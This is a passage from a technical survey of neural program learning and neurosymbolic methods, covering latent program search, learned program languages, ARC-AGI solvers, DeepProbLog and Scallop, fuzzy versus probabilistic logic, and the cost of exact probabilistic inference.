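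Approximate structure may be enough for language, but it is a weakness in long computations that have to be exact. McCoy and colleagues did not test such computations. Their arithmetic problems had three numbers between −9 and 9, and their Python lists had at most three letters. They did test whether their formula could predict the vectors for filler-role pairs left out when fitting it, and it did much better than a strong guessing baseline on every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic. But the language model may well have met those pairs in training, so this tests how regular its vectors are, not how it handles new combinations. Networks often handle new combinations badly, as in the SCAN test, and McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop symbolic structure only for combinations that occur in their training data.

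## Learned programming languages and programs not seen in training

Cai and colleagues proved that their network could add numbers of any length, but the program was always addition. In a different kind of test, called programming by example, a system gets a few input-output examples of a program not seen in training and must produce the output for a new input. Suppose the program turns 3, 1, 4 into 4, 3, 1, and 5, 9, 2 into 2, 5, 9. It moves the last item to the front, so 7, 8, 6 should become 6, 7, 8.

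A system can fail on a program not seen in training because it cannot represent the program, or because it could run the program but never finds it. The 2016 interpreters mostly had the second problem. Their hand-designed languages could express the right programs, but gradient descent often missed them, and Gaunt and colleagues found that conventional solvers did better. Two later systems learn the language and its interpreter together, so training can shape the language to suit gradient search.

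### A program as a point in a continuous space

*Searching Latent Program Spaces* (Macfarlane and Bonnet, 2024) describes the earlier of the two, the Latent Program Network, which represents a whole program as one vector. An encoder reads each example pair and outputs a normal distribution over vectors, because many different programs could explain a single pair. The system draws a vector from each distribution and averages them to get a first guess $z$. A decoder, which alone determines what program a vector represents, then predicts the output from $z$ and a new input.

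The first guess is often wrong, but the examples offer a way to check it. The system runs the decoder on the example inputs and measures the probability it gives to the correct outputs. The decoder is a neural network, so this probability has a gradient with respect to $z$, and the system can improve the program while leaving all the weights alone:

$$z_k = z_{k-1} + \alpha\, \nabla_z \sum_{i} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, z)\Big|_{z=z_{k-1}}$$

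Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the example inputs and outputs, and $\alpha$ is the step size. As a toy case, if the decoder adds $z$ to its input and the only example has input 2 and output 5, the search moves $z$ towards 3, which represents the program "add 3".

During training, the network predicts each output from the other examples of the same program. If the encoder also received the pair being predicted, it could copy the answer into $z$.

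Macfarlane and Bonnet first tested this on a simple task. The input is a black 10-by-10 grid with one blue cell, and the program pastes a particular 4-by-4 pattern at that cell. The network was right 3.2% of the time without search and 67.5% after 100 gradient steps. Including one search step in training made the space much easier to search, and accuracy after 100 steps rose to 99.5%. Picking the best of 250 random samples from the encoder gave 10.2%. On patterns unlike those in training, the network with gradient search reached 88%. A network that read the examples and answered in one pass got 0%, and it never got above 2% with test-time training, which further trains all its weights on the new examples.

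These programs are new, but they all perform the same operation and differ only in the pattern, so the search has to find a small picture rather than a new sequence of steps.

A harder test used ARC-AGI, François Chollet's collection of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. Macfarlane and Bonnet trained a network with 178 million weights on generated puzzles that resembled the official training set. On the official training puzzles, which the network had not seen, search raised the score from 69% to about 78%. On the official evaluation puzzles, which differ much more from the training data, search raised it from 7.75% to 15.5%. Test-time training reached about the same level with the same amount of computation. Macfarlane and Bonnet name the narrow range of training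 programs as a limitation.

The decoder is also limited to a single pass with the same amount of computation for every program, even one with twice as many steps.

### A learned language of discrete tokens

The Neural Language Interpreter (Macfarlane et al., ICLR 2026) replaces the single vector with a sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of 512, which have no meaning before training. One network, the inductor, reads the examples and proposes a program, and a second, the executor, applies its tokens one at a time. During training, programs have a fixed number of slots, ten or four depending on the task, and a special "skip" token fills the slots that shorter programs don't need.

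The inductor processes each example separately and produces one vector per slot. It averages these over the examples and turns each average into a list of 512 scores $l_t$, where $t$ is the slot. The system then has to choose a token in a way that still passes a gradient, and it does this with the Gumbel-softmax:

$$z_t = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{l_t + g_t}{\tau}\right)$$

The vector $g_t$ contains fresh Gumbel noise, one number per token. The formula adds this noise to the scores and applies a softmax, which gives a near-discrete random choice with a usable gradient. Picking the highest noisy score instead, as in the variant of the straight-through estimator described earlier, would select a single token. For example, if three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and noise of 0.1, 1.5 and −0.3, their noisy scores are 2.1, 2.5 and −0.3, so the second token has the highest score in this draw.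 Its weight is 0.69 at a temperature of 0.5, the lowest used in training.

The noise probably also stops the two networks from passing information through precise mixtures of tokens. Without it, the inductor could output 63% of one token and 37% of another, and the executor could learn to treat that mixture as a separate instruction. Noise changes the proportions on every run, so the executor can rely only on which token dominates.

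The executor starts from the input list and updates it once per slot:

$$n_t = d(s_{t-1},\, E_v^\top z_t), \qquad \tilde{\pi}_t = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{n_t + h_t}{\tau_d}\right)$$

$$\pi_t = z_{t,\text{skip}}\;\pi_{t-1} + (1 - z_{t,\text{skip}})\;\tilde{\pi}_t, \qquad s_t = E_{io}^\top \pi_t$$

The network $d$, which has the same weights at every step, receives the current state $s_{t-1}$ and the vector for the current token, $E_v^\top z_t$. It outputs scores $n_t$ for every possible symbol at every position in the list. A second Gumbel-softmax, with its own noise $h_t$ and temperature $\tau_d$, turns these scores into a candidate list $\tilde{\pi}_t$. The skip gate blends the old list with the candidate. For example, if a position held a 7, the candidate has a 3 there, and the skip token has a weight of 0.1, the blended position is 3 with probability 0.9 and 7 with probability 0.1.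 $E_{io}$ converts the blended list back into vectors for the next step.

This last conversion turns every intermediate result into a list of ordinary symbols, the same form as an input. Each token therefore receives the kind of data it was trained on, whichever token came before it. The discrete states in Mylonas and Spyropoulos's sorting network served a similar purpose.

Training needs only inputs and outputs, not program text or execution traces. The loss is the error on a held-out example plus a small penalty on the number of different tokens in use. The penalty sums, over every token and slot, the probability that at least one program in the batch uses that token in that slot. Twenty programs that share a token in a slot add 1 to this sum, while twenty programs with different tokens there add 20, so the penalty encourages token reuse.

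The temperature has to fall slowly. In the shift tasks described below, the inductor's temperature went from 8 to 0.5 over the first 20,000 of 100,000 training batches. When the drop took only 1,000 batches, the system failed completely, even on familiar programs. The system reached 41% when the drop took 5,000 batches and 100% when it took 10,000 or more.

### Searching for the program at test time

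Given a new task, the inductor makes a guess, and gradient search then improves it as in the Latent Program Network. The search starts from 1,024 randomly shifted copies of the guess (8,192 in the composition task below) and takes 100 gradient steps from each, lowering the temperatures as it goes. The system keeps the final program soft to avoid a discretisation gap, since choosing definite tokens could change the result. The program that runs is therefore not exactly the list of tokens a person can print out.

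Macfarlane and colleagues built three tests. In the first, mentioned earlier, the systems trained on shifts of one to five places and were tested on shifts of six to ten. In the second, they trained on shifts of seven to nine and were tested on one to three. In the third, they trained on more than 20 separate operations, such as reversing a list or adding 2 to every item, and were tested on combinations of two or more. The table shows accuracy on these new programs. The last two rows for the Latent Program Network differ only in how they search for a program, as do all the rows for the Neural Language Interpreter.

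| Method | Shifts of 6–10 | Shifts of 1–3 | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the examples in one pass | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Test-time training | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| Latent Program Network with discrete tokens, gradient search | 1% | 0% | 20% |
| Latent Program Network, first guess | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| Latent Program Network, gradient search | 3% | 0% | 29% |
| Neural Language Interpreter, first guess | 0% | 0% | 17% |
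| Neural Language Interpreter, sampling from the inductor | 10% | 0% | 23% |
| Neural Language Interpreter, gradient search | 99% | 100% | 91% |

Every method scored at least 95% on new inputs to familiar programs, so testing only on new inputs would not have distinguished the methods. The inductor alone did no better than the other networks on new programs. The learned language could express the new programs and the executor could run them, but the inductor did not propose them, and only gradient search found them reliably.

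In the printed programs for shifts, the learned token 231 shifts the list by one place and the learned token 476 shifts it by two. The program for a shift of five is 231 476 476. For a shift of eight, which never appeared in training, the search found 231 231 231 231 476 476.

The full system averaged 97% accuracy on new programs. Removing discrete program tokens, step-by-step execution, or discrete intermediate lists lowered accuracy to between 1% and 5%. Accuracy was also 5% without Gumbel noise in the executor, but 76% without it in the inductor. It was 24% without the skip token and 66% without the penalty on using many tokens.

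The shift tests are easier than they may sound, because a shift of ten places needs no more than ten slots, which the executor already had in training. Discrete search might also do well here. Tokens 231 and 476 can form only 2,046 sequences of up to ten tokens, while gradient search from 1,024 starts with 100 steps each takes 102,400 gradient steps. Macfarlane and colleagues did not compare gradient search with trying these sequences directly, but they name the computation needed for search as the main bottleneck and suggest evolutionary or local search as alternatives.

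The largest test of the Neural Language Interpreter used DeepCoder, a small language for processing lists. A typical program sorts 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, adds 1 to each item, keeps those above 3, and returns their sum, 15. The test programs were longer than those in training, or combined and ordered operations in new ways. The interpreter was competitive with ExeDec, although ExeDec learned from the true programs and the interpreter learned only from their inputs and outputs.

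It did better than the Latent Program Network on longer programs and on new combinations of operations. The Latent Program Network did better when operations came in a new order. It also did better when a known operation had to do something new, such as keeping a running total after training only on running differences and minimums, plausibly because recombining tokens cannot supply an operation that no token performs.

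Programs in the language also cannot branch, and its tokens take no arguments, so "add 3" and "add 4" need separate tokens.

### Programs compiled from a description

Many tasks, such as deciding whether a message is urgent, are easy to describe but hard to write as exact rules. *Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) turns a description of such a task into a small file that runs on a fixed language model. The model is the interpreter, and the file is the program.

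The compilation has two stages. An ordinary language model with 4 billion weights first rewrites the description more clearly and adds a few examples. A second model of the same size, which Zhang and colleagues trained for this purpose, reads the result and produces an adapter for the interpreter, a language model with only 0.6 billion weights. The adapter is a LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix and leaves the original unchanged:

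$$W' = W + BA, \qquad A = \sum_{n=1}^{64} \alpha_n^A A_n, \qquad B = \sum_{n=1}^{64} \alpha_n^B B_n$$

The matrices $A_n$ and $B_n$ are the same for every program, and the compiler chooses only the mixing coefficients $\alpha_n$. During training, the gradient passes through the frozen interpreter back to the compiler. A finished program is about 23 MB and can run repeatedly offline on a laptop. A new task needs only a new adapter.

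Zhang and colleagues trained the compiler on 10 million examples generated with GPT-5.2 and kept the test descriptions out of the training data. The small interpreter matched the reference answer 73.78% of the time with compiled programs and 9.84% with only the description. Qwen3-32B, a model about 50 times larger, scored 68.70% with only the description.

The test descriptions were new, but they came from the same generator as the training descriptions. On 1,618 user-submitted descriptions, which better measure how the system handles new programs, the compiled programs lost their advantage over the larger model, scoring 50.68% to its 51.85%.

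The compiled programs are reusable but not exact. An ordinary interpreter always does what the code prescribes, but the adapter only makes the right answer more likely. The compiler also doesn't test its adapter on examples and revise it, as gradient search does. Exact code can still be a poor fit for these tasks. Zhang and colleagues generated Python functions for 100 descriptions and tested each on four inputs, and 33 of the functions failed on all four. The compiled programs got 63.6% of those 132 cases right, but this doesn't rank the two methods overall, because the cases were chosen for Python's failures.

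### Discrete search and ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2, the second version of Chollet's puzzles, is a demanding test of whether a system can find programs not seen in training. Each puzzle has its own rule, usually a combination of two or more simpler ones, and the set excludes puzzles that brute-force search could solve.

Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, tackled this problem with AlexNot, a system that contains no neural network. Its evolutionary search repeatedly varies candidate programs and keeps the better ones. Explicitly coded pattern-matchers for basic concepts guide the search.

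A program can match the examples and still be wrong, a problem that *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) also raises for systems that write code. If the examples turn 3, 1, 4 into 4, 3, 1, and 5, 2, 9 into 9, 5, 2, the rule could be "move the last item to the front" or "sort from largest to smallest". These rules give different outputs for 7, 8, 6. AlexNot favours programs that compress the examples best, balancing errors against program complexity. Listing the colours of 100 cells with ten possible colours takes about 332 bits. A 40-bit rule that gets two cells wrong needs about 20 more bits to correct them, for a total of about 60.

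AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger call this on par with the top three entries in the 2025 contest, which ARC Prize, the organizer, lists at 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6%, at $0.20 per puzzle. AlexNot would have come third at less than a five-thousandth of the cost, but the comparison is loose because the contest used private puzzles and AlexNot's developers could look at the public ones. Combining AlexNot with the 2025 winner, a neural system, gave 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

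The best systems are now far more accurate than AlexNot, which is now notable for its cost and its readable programs. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in the results of 4 December 2026 scored 91.25% on the private puzzles and that four teams passed 85%. A higher score does not require a large pretrained model, since a network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

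One high-scoring entry also searches for discrete programs, but a language model proposes them. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, ran several copies of an open-weight model, and each copy wrote and tested its own programs for a puzzle. Another stage inspected their solutions and revised the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, using four graphics processors with a twelve-hour limit. AlexNot, by comparison, can process all 240 hidden puzzles in under five minutes.

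Like the Neural Language Interpreter, Frieder's system guesses a program, checks it and tries again, but without a gradient through the interpreter. The programs are ordinary code, so they can branch and take arguments, and they run exactly. The system's results on hidden puzzles are good evidence that such systems can find programs for unfamiliar rules. They are weaker evidence about entirely new kinds of program, because the language model may have trained on similar public puzzles and has certainly seen a great deal of code.

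## Training a perception network through an exact program

Unlike the puzzle-solving systems, which have to find a program, the systems in this section keep an exact program fixed and train a network through it, using only final answers as labels. In the digit-sum task, for example, the program is easy to write, and the network has to learn to read the images.

### Facts with probabilities

DeepProbLog extends ProbLog, a logic programming language. A logic program consists of facts and rules, where a rule states that a conclusion holds whenever certain conditions hold. In ProbLog, a fact can have a probability. Manhaeve and colleagues illustrate this with a burglar alarm. A burglary happens with probability 0.1 and an earthquake with probability 0.2, and either one sets off the alarm. Mary hears the alarm with probability 0.5, and if she hears it, she phones.

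The rules here are ordinary and exact, and only the facts are uncertain. Each combination of true and false facts is called a possible world, and three uncertain facts make eight worlds. The probability of a conclusion $q$ is the total probability of the worlds in which the rules lead to it:

$$P(q) = \sum_{w:\; q \text{ holds in } w}\;\; \prod_{f \text{ true in } w} p_f \prod_{f \text{ false in } w} (1-p_f)$$

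This sum is called a weighted model count because, in logic, a model of a statement is a world in which the statement is true. Mary phones in three worlds: one with only a burglary ($0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.04$), one with only an earthquake (0.09), and one with both (0.01). Their probabilities add up to 0.14.

Adding 0.1 and 0.2 to get the probability of the alarm and then multiplying by 0.5 gives 0.15, which is wrong because it counts the world with both events twice. Listing all the worlds avoids the mistake but quickly becomes infeasible. ProbLog instead turns the rules into a logical formula and compiles it into a circuit of additions and multiplications that counts each world once. The next section covers how much computation this step takes.

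### Neural predicates and the digit sum

In ProbLog a person writes down the probabilities. DeepProbLog adds the neural predicate, a statement whose probability comes from a neural network. The whole program for the digit sum takes two lines:

```
nn(reader, [A], M, [0,...,9]) :: digit(A, M).
addition(A, B, S) :- digit(A, M), digit(B, N), S is M + N.
```

The first line runs a network called `reader` on image A and uses its ten outputs as the probabilities that A shows each digit from 0 to 9. Each world contains exactly one digit for each image. The second line is the rule for adding.

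Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.6 of being a 2 and 0.4 of being a 3. For the second image, it gives 0.7 to a 3 and 0.3 to a 2. The label is 5. Two of the four possible worlds produce that sum, 2 + 3 and 3 + 2:

$$P(5) = 0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54$$

Training maximises the logarithm of this probability. Its derivatives with respect to the network's two outputs for the first image are

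$$\frac{\partial \log P(5)}{\partial\, p(\text{first is 2})} = \frac{0.7}{0.54} \approx 1.30, \qquad \frac{\partial \log P(5)}{\partial\, p(\text{first is 3})} = \frac{0.3}{0.54} \approx 0.56$$

Both derivatives are positive, because raising either probability alone would make a sum of 5 more likely. But the softmax makes the probabilities add up to 1, so one can rise only if another falls. After backpropagation through the softmax, the derivative is about +0.18 for the score of 2 and −0.18 for the score of 3. The network becomes more confident that the first image is a 2, even though the image was never labeled as a 2.

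If the sum is 5, the probability that the first image is a 2 is $0.42/0.54$, or about 0.78. The derivative, 0.18, is this probability minus the network's original estimate of 0.6.

This update strengthens the network's existing guess, which could be wrong because a 3 followed by a 2 also makes 5. Other training pairs resolve the ambiguity. A pair with the label 0 must be two zeros, and a pair with the label 18 must be two nines. Once the network recognises zeros, the label of any pair containing a zero gives the other digit. A later section covers programs whose outputs don't determine their symbols this well.

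The software gets these derivatives from the same circuit that computes the probability. Each value in the circuit becomes a pair, made up of a probability and its gradient, and the circuit adds and multiplies pairs:

$$(a, a') \oplus (b, b') = (a+b,\; a'+b'), \qquad (a, a') \otimes (b, b') = (ab,\; b\,a' + a\,b')$$

The second rule is the product rule from calculus. The circuit's output includes the derivative of the probability with respect to each of the network's outputs, and ordinary training methods propagate these derivatives back to the network's weights. Neither the logic program nor the network needs access to the other's internals.

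The program never becomes a mixture of instructions, so it doesn't need to be discretised afterwards. Counting worlds also avoids the independence error of the relaxed machines, which could treat two reads of the same uncertain register as independent and get an impossible total when adding it to itself. If the first image is a 2 with probability 0.6 or a 3 with probability 0.4, adding it to itself gives 4 or 6 with those same probabilities. The answer is never 5, because the image has only one digit in each world.

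### Recursion and provenance in Scallop

*Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) is a language that keeps this division of labour but lets the programmer choose how to calculate with uncertain facts. It is based on Datalog, a logic language from database research, and supports recursion, negation and counting.

Their main example is a simplified PacMan game on a five-by-five grid. A network takes an image of the maze and estimates the probability that each cell contains the player, the goal or an enemy. A short program then plans the next move. One rule defines a safe cell as one without an enemy, and a recursive rule extends a path by a step into a neighbouring safe cell. A move is good if it leads to a cell with a path to the goal.

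Scallop attaches a tag to every fact, and each derived fact gets a tag calculated from the tags of the facts behind it. A set of tags, together with the formulas for "and", "or" and "not", is called a provenance. The programmer can change the provenance without touching the rules. Three of the built-in ones are

- **max-min**, where the tag is a number, "and" takes the smaller of two tags and "or" takes the larger;
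- **add-mult**, where "and" multiplies and "or" adds, with a cap at 1;
- **top-k proofs**, where the tag is a list of the $k$ most probable ways to derive the fact, and weighted model counting turns the list into a probability at the end.

On the digit sum above, max-min gives 0.6, which is not the probability of any event. Add-mult gives the correct 0.54, but only because 2 + 3 and 3 + 2 cannot both be true. On the burglar alarm it double-counts and gives 0.15. Top-k proofs gives 0.42 on the digit sum with $k = 1$, because it keeps only 2 + 3, and 0.54 with $k \geq 2$. With $k = 2$ it also gets the alarm right, because each entry in the list records which facts it used, so the final count can avoid counting the overlap twice. With a large enough $k$ the method is exact on any program. Li and colleagues found that $k = 3$ usually works well with a reasonable amount of computation.

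Tags also affect how long a recursive program runs. An ordinary Datalog program applies its rules repeatedly and stops when no new facts appear. In one three-by-three maze, that happens after four rounds. But the first route Scallop found to the target cell had a max-min tag of only 0.1, because it probably ran into an enemy. A better route raised the tag to 0.2 in the fourth round, and a longer detour raised it to 0.9 in the sixth. Scallop therefore continues until the tags also stop changing, which took seven rounds here.

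### Where fuzzy logic and probability disagree

Max-min comes from fuzzy logic, in which every statement has a degree of truth between 0 and 1. A fixed formula calculates the degree of "A and B" from the degrees of A and B. Common choices are the minimum, the product, and the Łukasiewicz formula $\max(0,\, x+y-1)$.

No such formula can give the right probability in every case, because the probability of "A and B" depends on how A and B are related. The first image from the example is a 2 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4, and the probability that it is both is 0. If one image is a 2 with probability 0.6 and a separate image is a 3 with probability 0.4, the probability that both statements hold is 0.24. A formula that receives only the numbers 0.6 and 0.4 has to return the same value in both cases. The minimum returns 0.4 and the product returns 0.24, so both assign a positive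 probability to a single image being both a 2 and a 3. The Łukasiewicz formula returns 0, which is right for the single image but wrong for the pair.

The choice also determines which network outputs receive a gradient. The table applies each reading to the digit sum with the label 5. The last two columns give the derivative of the value, not of its logarithm.

| Reading | Value of "the sum is 5" | Derivative for "first is 2" | Derivative for "first is 3" |
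|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.54 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Fuzzy, minimum for "and", maximum for "or" | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |
| Fuzzy, product for "and", maximum for "or" | 0.42 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Fuzzy, Łukasiewicz formulas for both | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |

All three fuzzy versions ignore the possibility that the digits are 3 and 2. With the minimum, the second image also gets no gradient, because its value of 0.7 is larger than the first image's 0.6. If the network's early guesses are wrong, this kind of training provides less signal for correcting them.

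In practice the differences in accuracy are often modest. Li and colleagues compared the three provenances on nine tasks, and top-k proofs did best on six, add-mult on two and max-min on one. *NeSyCat Torch* (2026) compares a probabilistic system with Logic Tensor Networks, a well-known fuzzy one, on the digit sum. With the same image network and amount of training, the probabilistic system got 94.6% of sums right and the fuzzy one 93.5%. The fuzzy figure is inflated because it averages only the best 10 of 15 runs. About one run in five got stuck early, though a later version of the fuzzy system that works with logarithms solved that problem. Fuzzy formulas also take much less computation.

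Probabilities also help when the training labels are unreliable. In *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) replaced some of the digit-sum labels with random numbers from 0 to 18. They then added a fact to the program, "this label is noise", and learned its probability during training. When 60% of the labels were random, the learned probability was 61.8%. When 80% were random, the program got 73.2% of clean test sums right, compared with 46.4% without the extra fact and 8.8% for a plain network.

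### What the program adds

The same 2019 paper gives figures for the comparison with the plain 19-way classifier. The table shows accuracy on test pairs.

| Training pairs | Plain network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |

The advantage is largest when data are scarce, because the plain network must learn a hundred combinations of digits, while DeepProbLog's reader must learn only ten digits. The last figure, however, has a standard deviation of 25 points between runs. These results are old, but newer ones are similar. *NeSyCat Torch* reports 94.2% in a matched comparison with DeepProbLog's 92.2%.

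The gap is wider on longer numbers. DeepProbLog, trained only on sums of single digits, got 93.4% of sums of two-digit numbers right, and the drop from its single-digit accuracy comes almost entirely from having more digits to misread. The plain network, trained directly on sums of two-digit numbers, reached 60.9% with 15,000 examples and 1.3% with 1,500. *DPNL* (2026) trains on sums of long numbers and gets 83% of four-digit sums right with exact probabilities, but it runs out of time at eight digits.

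The sorting sketch from differentiable Forth is a good test of exact execution because the relaxed Forth machine had failed when trained on lists of four numbers. Manhaeve and colleagues rewrote the sketch as a logic program, with a neural predicate that decides whether to swap two neighbouring numbers. The program sorted lists of 64 perfectly after training on lists of any one length from two to six. Training time rose from 11 seconds for lists of two to 245 seconds for lists of six.

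In Li and colleagues' maze, the combined system won 99.4% of games after training on 50. A standard reinforcement-learning network, which had to learn everything from the images, won 84.9% after training on 50,000. They point out that their program contains the rules and the standard network had no access to them, so much of this thousandfold reduction in training games comes from knowing the rules.

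They also tested longer chains of reasoning with short stories about families, in which the system has to work out how two people are related. They trained on stories that need two or three steps and tested on stories that need up to ten. Plain language models lost accuracy steeply as the chains grew, while the Scallop system lost it more slowly. Its accuracy still fell because its language model extracted only 84.7% of the stated relationships correctly, and a long chain needs many of them.

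*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) replaced the logic program in the digit-sum task with four kinds of trainable neural layer, which helps separate the benefit of the program from that of merely having a second stage after the image reader. With the program, the reader identified 95.4% of individual digits. With the neural layers, it identified between 8.6% and 13.2%, about as many as by guessing. This result is weaker than it looks, because the sums might still have been right. Neural layers without a built-in rule for addition can work with any ten codes for the digits, so training doesn't push the reader to use its output for 3 when shown a 3. The comparison does show that the reader's symbols get their meaning from the program. The program took about eight times as long to train as the neural layers.

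A fixed program can also be useful even when no network is trained through it. Qian, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Inspired Neuro-Symbolic World Modeling and Logic Reasoning*, used Scallop to judge whether a drone can land safely. An image network with frozen weights labels what is on the ground, and Scallop rules, drafted by a language model and corrected by experts, decide which areas are safe. The system succeeded in 61 of 72 test scenarios, while four other systems succeeded in 37 to 57. An operator can swap in different rules for a rescue or a delivery without retraining the network.

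### Learning the rules as well

Inductive logic programming is the task of finding the rules themselves from background facts, examples that the rules should imply, and examples that they shouldn't. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) made this search differentiable. To learn what an even number is, for example, the system is told that 0 is zero, that 1 follows 0, 2 follows 1, and so on up to 10, and which of these numbers are even.

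A person writes a template that limits the form of the rules, such as how many variables they may use and whether they may refer to an invented helper concept. The system generates every rule that fits. Each concept needs two rules, so the system scores every pair, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It then applies all the pairs to the known facts, averages their conclusions, weighted by the pairs' probabilities, and merges the result with what it had before. After a fixed number of rounds, it compares its conclusions with the examples, and gradient descent adjusts the scores. One solution for even numbers is that 0 is even, and a number is even if the number two below it is even. The system invented "two below" as a helper concept.

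This system is a relaxed interpreter for logic programs, so it has the same independence error. It merges an old value $a$ with a new value $b$ as $a + b - ab$, which is correct only for independent evidence. If rule pairs with a total probability of 0.7 imply that 0 is even, the value for that conclusion is 0.7 after one round, 0.91 after two and 0.97 after three, even though each round uses the same evidence.

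Evans and Grefenstette tried computing "and" with the minimum, the product and the Łukasiewicz formula, using 200 random starts for each of 20 small tasks. For four of the tasks, the table shows the share of runs that were right on new data.

| Task | Product | Minimum | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 100% | 44% | 52% |
| Length of a list | 92.5% | 59% | 6% |
| Grandparent | 96.5% | 61% | 0% |
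| Multiples of three | 10% | 1.5% | 0% |

The product did at least as well as the other two on 19 of the 20 tasks, as they had expected from the gradients. The minimum passes a gradient only to the smaller of its two inputs, and the Łukasiewicz formula passes none to either input when the two add up to less than 1.

The rules contain only variables, not specific numbers, so a correct rule holds for inputs of any size. For example, the system learned multiples of three from the numbers 0 to 6, and its rules work for any number. A low success rate per run matters less than for an ordinary network, since one can run the system a hundred times and keep the rules that best fit the training examples. Unlike a conventional rule learner, the system also tolerates wrong labels. With 10% of the examples mislabelled, the error on new data was at or near zero on five of six tasks.

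Some tests used handwritten digits as input. The arrangement was the reverse of DeepProbLog's, because the image network had already learned to read digits and gradient descent adjusted only the rules. One task was to decide whether the left digit was smaller than the right one. The system still found the correct rules after Evans and Grefenstette removed 70% of the digit pairs from training, while a plain network got worse as they removed more.

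The method's main limit is memory, because the number of scores grows with the number of pairs of rules. To save memory, it allows relations between at most two things, which excludes the rule for the digit sum because that rule relates three.

*ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, 2026) uses neither templates nor scores for pairs of rules. For each condition that could appear in a rule, training chooses whether to include it, include its negation or leave it out. The system also replaces the product of the conditions' values with a weighted average that gives most of the weight to the smallest value. The product shrinks quickly when a rule has many uncertain conditions. For example, ten values of 0.9 multiply to 0.35, although their minimum is 0.9. The weighted average behaves almost like the minimum, but every input receives some gradient.

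Accuracy on artificial data with uncertain facts was 0.92 with this average and 0.76 with products. This result conflicts less with Evans and Grefenstette's than it first appears to, because their 20 tasks had facts that were definitely true or false and rules with only two conditions each, so the product could shrink only a little.

ANDRE learned correct rules for all ten classic tasks that Sharifi and colleagues tried. Their table lists Evans and Grefenstette's older system as failing on even numbers, but Evans and Grefenstette report that it solved this task in every run with one template, so the comparison is not entirely reliable. Sharifi and colleagues acknowledge that ANDRE mainly suits shallow rules and may struggle with deeply nested ones. Someone must also flatten the relationships in the data into a table of true-or-false columns before training.

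## When exact probabilities are too expensive to compute

To train a digit reader on sums, DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of all the readings that give the correct answer. Two $N$-digit numbers have $10^{2N}$ joint readings, which is 100 for single digits, 100 million for four-digit numbers and $10^{30}$ for fifteen-digit ones. In the tests that *DPNL* reports, DeepProbLog did not finish on numbers of three or more digits, and Scallop with exact probabilities ran out of time at two digits.

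### What the structure of a program can save

Addition has a shortcut. In the schoolbook method, the columns on the right affect those on the left only through the carry. A program can therefore work from right to left and store just two numbers per column: the probability that the digits so far match the label and send no carry, and the probability that they match and send a carry of 1. If $s_k$ is the label's digit in column $k$, and $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the reader's probabilities for the two images in that column, then

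$$\alpha_k(c') = \sum_{c}\;\sum_{a+b+c\,=\,s_k+10c'} p_k(a)\,q_k(b)\,\alpha_{k-1}(c)$$

where $c$ is the incoming carry and $c'$ the outgoing one.

Suppose we want the probability that two two-digit numbers, given as images of their digits, add up to 63. In the ones column, the first image is an 8 with probability 0.9 or a 0 with probability 0.1, and the second is a 5 (0.8) or a 3 (0.2). The ones digits can produce a 3 as 8 + 5, with a carry (0.72), or as 0 + 3, without one (0.02). In the tens column, the first image is certainly a 2, and the second is a 3 (0.7) or a 4 (0.3). To produce a 6, the second digit must be a 3 if there is a carry and a 4 if there isn't. The probability of 63 is therefore $0.72 \times 0.7 + 0.02 \times 0.3 = 0.51$. Each column has 100 pairs of digits and two possible carries, so fifteen-digit numbers take about 3,000 such products instead of one for each of the $10^{30}$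 possible pairs of numbers.

Many programs can't summarize their earlier steps in something as small as a carry. To find the probability that 81 handwritten digits form a valid Sudoku grid, a program could work row by row, but it would have to remember which digits each column has used. After the first row there are already 362,880 possibilities. Even for addition, the software benefits only if the program is written to add column by column. The usual logic program works out both numbers in full before adding them, so the software can't use the shortcut.

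In general, exact weighted model counting is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem of counting solutions that are easy to check one at a time. If each of $n$ facts is independently true with probability one half, the probability of a statement times $2^n$ is the number of worlds in which it is true. An algorithm for computing exact probabilities could therefore count the solutions of any logical puzzle, and no known algorithm does that in a reasonable time for all puzzles.

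Training needs only useful gradients, which an approximation might provide, but *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) proves that no polynomial-time method can approximate them with guaranteed accuracy on every program unless RP = NP. If RP = NP, randomised algorithms could quickly solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists consider intractable. The gradient equals a symbol's probability given the label minus the neural network's original estimate. A method that could reliably estimate the probability given the label could solve a puzzle by fixing one unknown at a time to its more probable value.

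*EM-NeSy* (Seibt, De Raedt and Marra, 2026) builds a training method on the same formula. It can use any inference software, differentiable or not, to estimate each symbol's probability given the label. The network then trains on these estimates as if they were ordinary labels. In the earlier digit example, the network's own estimate was 0.6, and it would train towards 0.78. If the estimates are exact, the gradient is identical to DeepProbLog's. Approximate methods are easier to use because no gradient has to pass through the program.

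### Keeping only the most probable derivations

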